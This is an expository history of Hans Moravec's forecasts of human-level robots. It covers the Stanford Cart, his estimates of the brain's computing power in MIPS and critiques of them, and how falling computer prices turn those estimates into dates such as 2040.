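# Hans Moravec's forecast of robot generations from lizard-level to human-level minds and beyond

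## Moravec, the universal robot and the measure of computing power

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who published a series of forecasts between 1988 and 2003 of when machines would match the human mind. The best known, *Rise of the Robots*, appeared in *Scientific American* in December 1999. In it, Moravec predicted that by 2010 mobile robots as big as people would have mental abilities similar in many respects to a lizard's, enough for vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. He expected a freely moving machine with the intellect of a human being by 2040. He placed a mouse-like generation and a monkey-like one between the two, and thought robots would surpass people "well before 2050". The line under the article's headline gives 2050 as the year when robot brains start to rival human ones, but Moravec's own first-person text gives 2040.

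Moravec got these dates by estimating how much computing a brain does, looking at how fast computers were getting cheaper, and working out when a machine with that much computing would become affordable. In *Power and Presence*, a summary of one chapter of his second book, Moravec (1998) wrote that intelligent machines arrive at a rate "paced by the growth of computing power".

### The Stanford Cart

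Hans Moravec was born in Austria in 1948 and grew up mostly in Montreal. He built his first robot at the age of ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, according to his online curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*. In 1971 he went to Stanford University, where he wrote his doctorate under Tom Binford and John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He finished in 1980 and moved that year to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, a company that makes camera-guided industrial vehicles. He set out his view of the future in two popular books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and was a technical consultant on the second *Robocop* film.

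Moravec's doctorate concerned the Stanford Cart, a vehicle the size of a card table. Mechanical engineers at Stanford had built it in the early 1960s, under a NASA contract, to study how an operator on Earth might steer a rover on the Moon. The university's AI laboratory later acquired it for free, without its electronics. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) described a program that drove the Cart through cluttered spaces using only the pictures from its television camera. The program ran on a mainframe linked to the Cart by radio. At each stop it picked out distinctive points in the image, found the same points in pictures taken from slightly different positions, and used the shifts between pictures to calculate how far away each point was. Then it planned a path around the obstacles, moved the Cart forward about a metre and started again.

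Moravec had the most trouble measuring distances. At first he relied on the Cart's own motion to supply the different viewpoints, and the calculation was wrong 10 to 20 percent of the time. Even at 10 percent, if the errors are independent, the chance of twenty steps in a row without an error is only about one in eight. Around then he was keeping small lizards in a terrarium, and he noticed that a lizard would fix one eye on a fly and sway its head slowly from side to side before pouncing. So he built a motorised slide that moved the camera sideways in precise steps and took nine pictures each time the Cart stopped. This made the method work.

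The Cart took ten to fifteen minutes to travel each metre, and a whole course could take five hours, about as long as the video system's battery lasted. Moravec could get enough time on the shared mainframe only on some weekends and between two and six on some mornings. In the better indoor runs, the Cart steered around chairs and cardboard shapes with almost no mistakes. Outdoors, the program lost track of the Cart's position, partly because the shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops, and the Cart ran into a cardboard icosahedron. The program always detected chairs but failed to detect plain white cardboard shapes about half the time.

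Later accounts, including *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), say the Cart travelled 30 metres in five hours. The full runs Moravec recorded in his 1980 thesis were about 20 metres. The Cart took ten to fifteen minutes to travel a metre, so it could cover 20 to 30 metres in five hours, and the discrepancy is no larger than this variation.

### MIPS, price-performance and doubling time

The Cart's mainframe ran at roughly 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second, and MIPS became Moravec's usual unit of computing power. An instruction is a small piece of work, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. The unit is crude because an instruction on one chip can accomplish more than an instruction on another. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, noted in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* that MIPS also does not convert directly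 into floating-point operations per second, another common measure of computing speed. This crudeness mattered little for Moravec's purposes, since the gaps he cared about were factors of a thousand or a million. By the late 1990s he put the whole human brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Forecasting when people will build and sell such machines also requires price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys. Moravec expressed it as MIPS per $1,000. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that a low-end personal computer gave 1 MIPS for $1,000 in 1990. In 1999, Apple's iBook laptop gave more than 500 MIPS for $1,600, or a little over 300 MIPS per $1,000.

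The doubling time is how long such a quantity takes to double. Going from 1 to 300 takes a little more than eight doublings, and eight doublings in nine years means one about every thirteen months. That agrees with Moravec's own statement that computing per dollar doubled each year in the 1990s. Small differences in the doubling time have very large effects over a few decades:

- Doubling every two years, 20 years bring 10 doublings: 2^10, or about 1,000 times as much computing per dollar.
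- Doubling every year, 20 years bring 20 doublings: 2^20, or about 1,000,000 times as much.

Moravec used both rates, for different stretches of the twentieth century, and a forecaster who picks the wrong one will miss by decades. Price-performance also differs from the power of the computer a researcher actually has. From 1960 to 1990, AI laboratories mostly used the gains to buy cheaper and more numerous machines, and their programs kept running at about 1 MIPS.

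### What Moravec meant by a universal robot

Computer scientists call a machine universal if it can carry out any set of instructions. Almost every computer is universal in this sense. The same laptop can do accounts, play chess or edit film, depending on the program. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) applied the idea to physical work. His universal robot is a mass-produced mobile robot that people can program for almost any chore, much as they program a personal computer to handle information. One machine might clean bathrooms, weed a lawn, tune up a particular make of car and investigate a bomb threat. Each job would need its own software, and some would need an extra tool or sensor.

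In 1999 Moravec counted about 10,000 mobile robots at work worldwide, most of which followed signal wires under factory floors. Laying the wires cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the robots' routes were then fixed. He expected the universal robot to succeed commercially because a customer could put it to work without a specialist.

All four of Moravec's generations are universal robots, and they differ in mental power. The last is human-level, which for him means matching people in seeing and moving as well as across the full range of mental tasks. A program that reasoned as well as any person but could not find its way around a kitchen would therefore fall short of his forecast for 2040.

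A superintelligence is a machine that is far better than people at practically every mental task. Moravec rarely used the word, though in 2000 he wrote about "tame" superintelligences that people might create to protect and support them for a while.

### Moravec's paradox

By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play a good game of checkers. In the early 1970s research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers so that programs could gather information directly from the world. Moravec called the result "a shock". The pure reasoning programs did their jobs about as well as college freshmen, but even the best robot programs needed hours to locate and lift a handful of blocks, and many of their attempts came to nothing. A six-month-old child could do much better. Little had changed twenty years later, when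 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

Moravec's paradox is that reasoning, which people find hard, proved easier for computers than seeing and moving, which people find easy. Moravec stated it in *Mind Children*, and Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and others made the same observation in the 1980s.

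Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved well were more likely to survive, so large parts of the human brain are now superbly organised for seeing and moving. People don't notice this skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it clumsily, but people couldn't see how clumsily until they had computers to compare themselves with.

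Computers outperform people most at arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years of the nineteenth century calculating pi by hand to 707 decimal places, but his result was wrong after the 527th. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months. To show how much of the brain's capacity such work wastes, Moravec imagined a surgeon rewiring a brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. The rewired brain would perform 10^12 calculations a second, a million times as many as a 1-MIPS computer. In 1991 he had estimated that an average computer was roughly a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

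On this account, Moravec's paradox has as much to do with people as with machines. In his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec called reasoning programs and robot programs equally shallow, and argued that the reasoning programs looked impressive because people are weak at the tasks they performed. He had earlier described human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Growing computing power was a flood rising over this landscape, and in 1998 he predicted that it would cover the peaks in about another half century.

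The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would need a broad sample of tasks, each scored for how hard it is for people and for machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, such as playing soccer (easy for people, hard for machines) or searching the web (the reverse). They pass over tasks that are easy for both, like judging the brightness of an image, and tasks that are hard for both, like predicting stock prices. Leaving out those two groups produces a strong negative correlation, whether or not one exists across all tasks. Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that a machine could acquire without the older abilities underneath it. Moravec partly conceded this in *Mind Children*, where he described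 reasoning as a thin veneer that works only because sensory and motor knowledge supports it.

The sampling objection works well against the paradox as a law about all tasks, but less well against Moravec's use of it to explain why one line of research had fallen so far behind another. Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision, long a standard example of a problem too hard for machines, where performance rose sharply around 2012. But his own account of the breakthrough sounds much like Moravec's diagnosis, since he says the main ideas dated from the 1980s and the breakthrough required graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once.

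Moravec said what evidence would prove him wrong. If computing power is what robots lack, they should match one animal after another, and finally people, as that power grows. If something else is missing, he wrote in 1999, researchers will someday find particular human or animal skills that robots still lack even with computers powerful enough to match a whole brain. He saw no evidence of this yet.

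### Two questions, two answers

In *Robot*, Moravec forecasts that machines will reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. The dates are so close that it is easy to confuse the question of when machines will reach the human level with the question of how long they will then take to go far beyond it.

The two answers rest on different grounds. The first depends on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, on the price of computers, and on the assumption that good enough software will follow the hardware. The second depends on what human-level machines do once they exist, especially how much they speed up research, including research into their own design. He could be right about one and wrong by decades about the other. Surpassing people is also a weaker claim than superintelligence, since a machine could be slightly better than the best human in every field without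 being far above the human level. On his home page, *Hans Moravec*, he summarized his long-range forecast as "Fully intelligent robots before 2050", which answers only the first question.

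## 1974 to 1998: estimating how much computing a brain is worth

Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power while he was working on computer vision at Stanford. The laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow to do even simple stereo vision in real time, and vision is only part of what a brain does. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) he recalled that his first estimate, which he wrote up in 1974, was about 10^12 operations per second, a million times the speed of the PDP-10. His estimate was 10^13 in 1988 and 10^14, or 100 million MIPS, by 1998.

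All three figures are estimates of human-equivalent computing, meaning enough computing power to do what a human brain does, given good enough software. They differ mostly because Moravec changed what he was counting.

### The 1970s: counting switches

Moravec needed a measure that applied to both brains and computers, and in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) he took one from information theory. If a system can move to any of N equally likely next states, and each move takes t seconds, its computing power is log2(N) / t bits per second. By this measure, a rock has a computing power of about zero because its next state is predictable.

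Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not and can switch once a millisecond. The number of possible next states is 2 to the power of 40 billion, which gives 40 billion bits per millisecond, or 4 × 10^13 bits per second.

The PDP-10 executed one instruction each microsecond. Each instruction was one of 2^5 kinds and used one of 2^4 internal registers and one of 2^18 memory locations, which makes 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. But many sequences of instructions produce the same result in a different order, so Moravec subtracted 18.5 million bits per second and rounded the remaining 8.5 million up to 10^7. The brain was therefore about four million times as powerful as the PDP-10 by his estimate, a ratio he called "about a million". A million machines running at 1 MIPS each would perform 10^12 instructions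 per second, the figure he remembered in 2004.

Moravec acknowledged that some of his assumptions could be challenged. A thousand switches a second is a high estimate for a neuron, but treating a neuron as a single switch underestimates it, since it has thousands of connections to other neurons. The larger problem is that the method counts every state a brain could reach, even if reaching it does nothing useful.

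Moravec also made a second estimate, based on vision. He took the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, to be a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image, such as finding edges. At ten images a second, the visual system would perform 10,000 such operations a second on a million-point picture. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one, so the visual system was at least 1.6 million times as fast. Moravec cut this ratio to about 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), he added that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so the whole brain again equals about a million PDP-10s.

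The agreement between the two estimates doesn't depend on the tenfold cut, though the cut looks convenient. Before rounding, the estimate based on vision is 1.6 million machines with the cut and 16 million without it, and the estimate based on the neuron count is between four and five million.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought existing computers were powerful enough for AI. Moravec remembered him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy's notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), are more guarded. He believed that the computers of the time, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision", but he saw no guarantee that current ideas would get there even with a billion times the processing power. He also granted that the shortest path to AI might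 well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

McCarthy's best point was that if speed were all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate humanlike vision on a single picture, very slowly. If a simple operation takes 160 seconds and human vision applies a thousand of them to a picture, a PDP-10 could process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A newer model would take about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

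Moravec didn't directly address the objection that a slow computer could still run the right program eventually in anything he published at the time, but a passage in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) comes close. His Cart program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped, so each experiment took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, stretching the experiments to days or weeks. The passage implies that researchers with a slow computer could not test enough ideas to find the right program. This is a reasonable answer, but it replaces a claim about how much computing a mind needs with one about how much researchers need, which is much harder to estimate.

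The two men were also thinking of different tasks. In *Ripples and Puddles* Moravec conceded that existing hardware could seem sufficient for reasoning, but he called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

### 1988: the retina estimate

For his book *Mind Children*, Moravec wanted a more careful estimate. He based it on the retina rather than a count of switches, because the retina is nervous tissue whose function engineers already knew how to program. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, gives the calculation.

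The retina is a thin sheet of neurons at the back of the eye. About 100 million light-sensitive cells detect the image. Other cells average the signals over large and small patches, and others compare these averages with each other and with the signals from a moment earlier to detect spots, lines and motion. A million ganglion cells then send the results to the brain through their long fibres, which form the optic nerve. Each fibre delivers about ten results a second. Computer vision researchers had spent twenty years writing programs to detect the same features in television pictures, and an efficient program needed at least 100 instructions for each result.

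By this estimate, matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, about the power of a Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time. Moravec then scaled this figure up to the whole brain, which has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. He chose "a compromise factor of 10,000", the geometric mean of the two ratios, and got 10^13 instructions per second.

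In 2004 Moravec remembered having scaled this version by neuron count. That can't be right, since neuron count alone would have given 10^12.

The retina estimate improves on the earlier method because it compares two systems by their output, though the economist Robin Hanson and others later pressed Moravec on what computing power can and cannot do. If a program can detect the same edges and motions as the retina, it doesn't matter how many times a neuron switches. The weak step is the multiplication that follows, because it assumes that a gram of any other part of the brain does about as much computing as a gram of retina.

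The computer scientist Ralph Merkle tried several methods in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989). He put the retina at 10^10 additions per second, ten times Moravec's figure, because he assumed it produced results 100 times a second rather than ten. Scaling by the number of nerve cells, he estimated 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the brain. His estimate is less independent of Moravec's than it looks, because he took the number of additions from Tom Binford, whom Moravec knew from Stanford, and he thanked Moravec for his comments.

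Merkle's energy calculation is more independent. He calculated that sending a nerve impulse one millimetre along a fibre takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules. If the brain uses 10 watts for computing, its impulses can travel at most 10 / (5 × 10^-15) = 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second in total. He estimated that a signal passes about one synapse, or connection between neurons, per millimetre, so the limit is also about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. Multiplying 10^15 synapses by ten operations per second each gave 10^16. Merkle concluded that the brain's raw power lies between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. His methods give different results mainly because they count different operations, and an addition that helps to detect an edge involves more work than one impulse crossing one synapse.

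### 1998: scaling by volume

In his 1998 paper Moravec kept the retina and dropped the compromise. He now scaled by volume alone, and by 1999 he was using weight, which comes to nearly the same thing for tissue that is mostly water. The full calculation runs as follows:

- A million image regions, each with 10 detections a second, make 10 million detections a second.
- At 100 instructions for each detection, this is a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
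- The brain weighs about 1,500 grams and the retina's processing circuitry about 0.02 grams, so the brain is 75,000 times heavier.
- 75,000 × 1,000 MIPS is 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded to 100 million.

The weight of the circuitry is approximate. Moravec described it as a patch two centimetres across and a tenth of a millimetre thick, and a disc of that size would weigh about 0.03 grams. Using that weight would lower the estimate to 50 million MIPS, a small change given how rough the estimate is.

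The choice between neurons and volume matters much more. Moravec favoured volume, arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same materials and energy. Natural selection should therefore get as much computing as it can out of each cubic millimetre, however many cells that takes. The argument is plausible, but he had no second piece of tissue to test it on.

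Moravec's figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina, which has 100 million neurons, works out to 10 instructions per second for each neuron. His figure of 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, which has 100 billion neurons, works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each. He was in effect assuming that an average brain neuron does a hundred times as much computing as a retinal one.

Moravec's estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons accomplishes together, as an edge-detecting program reproduces the work of a patch of retina without imitating its cells. He pointed out that simulating a single neuron would probably take more than 1,000 instructions per second, since a neuron can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second.

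He also thought thirty years of computer vision supported the general scale of his estimate. A program could track a white line with 1 MIPS, follow a complicated grey patch with 10 MIPS, as cruise missiles did, and follow a road with 100 MIPS. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse three-dimensional sense of space. Programs that found three-dimensional objects in clutter took about an hour at 10 MIPS, and he judged that doing this at a useful speed would require 10,000 MIPS. He had no data beyond that, and his figure for the human brain is another 10,000 times higher.

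### Animals and memory

The same conversion gives a rating for any animal whose brain size is known. Moravec rated a guppy at 1,000 MIPS, 1/100,000 of the human figure. That corresponds to 0.015 grams of brain, about as much tissue as the retina's circuitry. A mouse's brain is about a thousandth the size of a person's, so it rates 100,000 MIPS. He rated a monkey at 5 million MIPS, which corresponds to a brain of about 75 grams.

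Moravec based his estimates for insects on their number of neurons. A housefly has about 100,000, so at 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, it rates 100 MIPS. The computer in Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle, had the same power. If he had used the retina's rate of 10 instructions per second per neuron, the fly would have rated 1 MIPS, no more than the computer that drove the Cart.

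A program needs memory as well as speed. Moravec assumed that the brain stores most of its memory in its synapses, and that each synapse has enough distinguishable states to hold about one byte. With 100 trillion synapses, the brain would hold 100 million megabytes. He was pleased that this gave one megabyte for each MIPS, roughly the ratio computers had kept for decades. A medium-sized machine of 1980 had a million bytes and performed a million calculations a second, and a supercomputer of 1990 had a billion of each.

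The match is weak evidence for the speed estimate. Computers stay near the ratio because buyers balance spending on memory against spending on speed, and a machine with one megabyte per MIPS takes about a second to run through its memory, which suits human users. Moravec himself said that engineers had fitted computers to human timescales. The figure of one byte per synapse was a convenient guess, though Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, wrote that experience with neural models seemed to support it.

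### The check against Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and Moravec used the match to test his figure. Deep Blue had 256 special-purpose chips and examined 200 million positions a second. A chess program on an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so matching Deep Blue would have taken 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS. On tasks other than chess, Deep Blue ran at only about 1,000 MIPS.

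Three million MIPS is about 1/30 of 100 million. Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well, so Moravec reasoned that the figures were consistent if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. In the preview of his book's third chapter, he found this plausible for Kasparov, "but hardly anyone else". He took the result as support for the retina estimate.

Nobody measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's power by his own estimate of the brain's, so the figure can't confirm that estimate. If the brain were worth 10 million MIPS, as he had thought in 1988, Kasparov's efficiency would have to be about 1/3. If it were worth 10 billion, it would be about 1/3,000. A reader could call any of these plausible, because human efficiency at unnatural tasks can fall almost anywhere. By Moravec's reckoning, people do general calculation at less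 than a millionth of a MIPS, an efficiency of less than one part in 10^14.

The match suggests only that the brain is worth at least 3 million MIPS, because its efficiency can't exceed 1. Even that holds only if winning at chess takes that much computing. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, but Kasparov didn't. A program with better judgement could play as well as Deep Blue while examining far fewer positions, and the same calculation would then give a lower figure for Kasparov's brain.

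### Sandberg, Hughes and Moravec's replies

The journal that published the 1998 paper also published *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), an exchange between Moravec and his readers. Sandberg thought the estimates of brain capacity looked fairly robust, but he objected to using the retina as a sample. The retina is highly optimised and repetitive, and it has to be a flat sheet to work as a light detector. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network and might do much more computing for its size.

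Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he knew of one with a convincing counterpart in computing. He didn't think anyone could tell which way this skewed his estimate of the brain's computing power. Evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computing into the retina because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, which would make his estimate too high. Or the rest of the brain, free of those constraints, may have evolved better designs, which would make it too low.

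Sandberg also offered a rival calculation. The cortex has about 30 billion cells, arranged in columns of around 100, and each column represents one unit of thought. He took this to make about 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1 percent of the others, there are 10^8 × 10^8 × 0.01 = 10^14 links. At 100 signals a second on each link, and one instruction to handle each signal, the brain needs 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS, which is a hundred times Moravec's figure.

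His estimate is very sensitive to rounding. Thirty billion cells divided by 100 is 300 million columns, which he rounded to 100 million. Because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, the unrounded answer is about nine times higher. Moravec had a more fundamental objection. Although he had used neural switching events himself in the 1970s, he didn't think counting them was a useful way to measure computation, since the arrangement of the parts can make an enormous difference to what a given amount of switching achieves. He wrote that what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it".

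Another of Sandberg's remarks seems to be backwards. He thought Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes, and that the 10^8 MIPS might therefore be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But he put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina at 10^8, so the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons. Multiplying that ratio by the 1,000 MIPS estimated for the retina gives 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure 10 to 100 times too large.

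Paul Hughes, another commentator, asked why Moravec treated neurons as simple on-off switches. Neurons contain a scaffolding of tiny tubes called microtubules, and Hughes argued that if these help process information, the estimate would have to rise at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his comparison started from the retina as a whole. Since a 1,000-MIPS computer can produce similar results, he argued, the estimate already includes any contribution from microtubules, unless the retina does something that nobody yet suspects. Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, noted that microtubules occur in the cells of all animals and plants, and he saw no evidence that they compute anything.

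Moravec's reply succeeds for the retina, but it doesn't quite settle the question for the brain. Sandberg's objection about untypical tissue still applies, because structures inside cells might do more in the cortex than in the eye.

### Later estimates

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil based his estimate on the connections between neurons. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Other estimates are higher. *Energetics of the brain and AI*, an essay on Sandberg's website, gives 10^18 as the median of several estimates that AI Impacts had collected, and reports that its writer had once used 10^22 to 10^25 to be on the safe side.

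The most thorough review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computing in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is an arithmetic operation on numbers with a movable decimal point, and it is only roughly comparable to one of Moravec's instructions.

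Carlsmith compared four approaches. The first was to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance, and from this he found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough. The second, Moravec's, was to scale up from a part of the brain whose function people can already program. The third used the brain's energy budget and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. The fourth, which he discussed only briefly, used the amount of communication inside the brain.

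Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent. Moravec's 10^14 is well within the plausible range, a factor of ten below Carlsmith's central figure.

That agreement depends little on the retina, because Carlsmith gave less weight to retina-based estimates like Moravec's. He doubted that anyone knew how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. This doubt bears on Moravec's answer to Hughes, which held only if the retina does nothing unsuspected. Carlsmith was also unsure how far the retina resembles the rest of the brain, a doubt Sandberg shared. Some newer neural-network models of retinal cells suggested higher numbers, though Carlsmith considered them very weak evidence.

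Carlsmith also acknowledged how little neuroscience can settle. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He avoided calling any number the brain's equivalent, because he was asking how much computing would be enough, and a cleverly designed program might need much less.

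### How far an error moves the date

Moravec wanted to forecast when computers would become cheap enough, and even estimates that differ by factors of a thousand can be useful for that. If price-performance keeps doubling, an estimate that is wrong by a factor k moves the date by the doubling time multiplied by log2(k). For a hundredfold error, log2(100) is about 6.6, so the date moves by about 7 years if price-performance doubles every year and by about 13 if it doubles every two years. Moravec made the same conversion in a reply to Hanson, where he described a hundredfold increase in computing power as "about a seven year advantage".

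The table shows how far each estimate would move a date based on 10^14 operations per second.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | 7 years earlier | 13 years earlier |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 3 years earlier | 7 years earlier |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 3 years later | 7 years later |
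| Sandberg, 1998 | 10^16 | 7 years later | 13 years later |
| Carlsmith, top of plausible range | 10^17 | 10 years later | 20 years later |
| Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 10^21 | 23 years later | 47 years later |

Carlsmith's plausible range runs from 10^13 to 10^17, a factor of 10,000, which spreads the hardware's arrival date over about 13 years at the faster rate and 27 at the slower one. Moravec could therefore be badly wrong about the brain and still be roughly right about the date, provided computers kept getting cheaper at the rate he assumed. If prices stopped falling, matching a brain that needed a hundred times more computing would cost a hundred times as much, however long people waited.

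## 1988 to 1998: turning computer prices into dates for human-level machines

To turn an amount of computing into a date, a forecaster has to decide how fast computers are getting cheaper and how much somebody will pay for one. Suppose the brain is worth C instructions per second, a dollar now buys p instructions per second, and the buyer has B dollars. The best machine the buyer can afford today is too weak by a factor of C / (p × B). If price-performance doubles every T years, the wait is

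T × log2(C / (p × B)) years.

Moravec worked from graphs, but his dates follow this rule. Between 1976 and 1998 he raised his estimate of C a hundredfold and revised T several times. He changed B far more, from billions of dollars for a national project to $1,000 for a personal computer.

### The 1970s: a million small computers

Moravec's first price data, in his 1976 memo on raw power, put the price of a transistor at $100 in 1951, $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965. He concluded that electronics became ten times cheaper every five years, counting gains in speed and reliability, which is equivalent to halving in price about every 18 months. Prices fell faster when a component reached a mass market, as transistors had with portable radios. He expected the same for microprocessors, so he forecast a hundredfold fall in the cost of computing over five years and a tenfold fall over the next five.

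In 1976, a small processor and some memory cost $1,000 when ordered in bulk. Moravec thought this hardware was somewhat less powerful than his laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe, and that a million such units would match a brain. They would cost $1 billion then, or $1 million after ten years of falling prices. In a later version of the essay, he supposed that software would keep pace, so that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years. After another 15 years, they would cost no more than a pocket calculator.

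Recalling the plan in 2004, Moravec said he had thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme could connect a million microprocessors in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. The essay gives a price of $1 million, thousands of times less. The two figures may describe the same machine at different dates, since a million processors cost $1 billion at 1976 prices, and he expected the network joining them to cost no more than that.

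By Moravec's later figures, the ten-year date was about 15 years too early even for the hardware. A million MIPS for $1 million is 1,000 MIPS per $1,000, and Apple's iBook offered only about a third of that in 1999. The error came partly from his starting point. He thought $1,000 already bought nearly the computing power of a PDP-10 in 1976, but in his 1998 paper the price of 1 MIPS doesn't fall to $1,000 until 1990.

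Moravec expected the software to follow because he thought researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the computing power to run them. He compared AI to flight, arguing that designing an aircraft with a weak engine is heartbreaking work, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. John McCarthy shared his general optimism, but in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* he called the claim about brute-force solutions "simply false".

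Two years later Moravec was less hopeful about the cost. The best scientific computers of 1978 cost $10 million each, and he calculated that 10,000 of them together would match a brain. At $100 billion, he wrote, this was "an offer easily refused". He expected costs to fall by a factor of 10,000 in 20 years, which would bring the price down to $10 million by the start of the twenty-first century. This forecast held up well. In 1998 he reported that the largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, so $10 million bought roughly the million MIPS he had originally thought a brain required. By then, however, he had raised that estimate to 100 million MIPS.

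The 1978 essay also reached a date without using prices, by comparing evolution with engineering. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, about 300 million more to get to simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to get to people. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and what Moravec called semi-intelligent machines by 1980. One more 30-year step gives truly smart machines by 2010. The analogy depends on which inventions count as equivalent to a worm or a simple vertebrate.

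Moravec gave up on the Apollo-scale project because nobody was going to pay for it. By the end of the 1970s he hoped instead for an effort like the one that went into nuclear weapons laboratories, and thought it could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he doubted that AI research would get even one supercomputer. He decided to make the case more carefully in a book, and to ask when computing would be cheap enough that no special project was necessary.

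### *Mind Children*: "Human equivalence in 40 years"

Moravec now needed a price curve for whole computers over a much longer period. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article about a recent interview with him, describes how he spent months in libraries working out how much calculation a dollar had bought over the previous hundred years. He started with clerks using pen and paper, then moved on to mechanical calculators, vacuum-tube computers and silicon chips. On a logarithmic chart, the figures formed a steeply rising line that crossed a flat line representing the human brain about 40 years in the future.

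In *Mind Children*, under the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years", Moravec (1988) projected when computers would reach 10 teraops, or 10^13 operations per second. If the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have that power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

The two dates are consistent, because the personal computer is 10,000 times cheaper, which takes a little over 13 doublings, or 20 years at 18 months each and 27 years at two years each. In 2004 Moravec remembered the forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. A $10,000 machine would arrive three or four doublings before a $1,000 one, in about 2023 to 2025, so the forecast he remembered is close to the original despite the different price.

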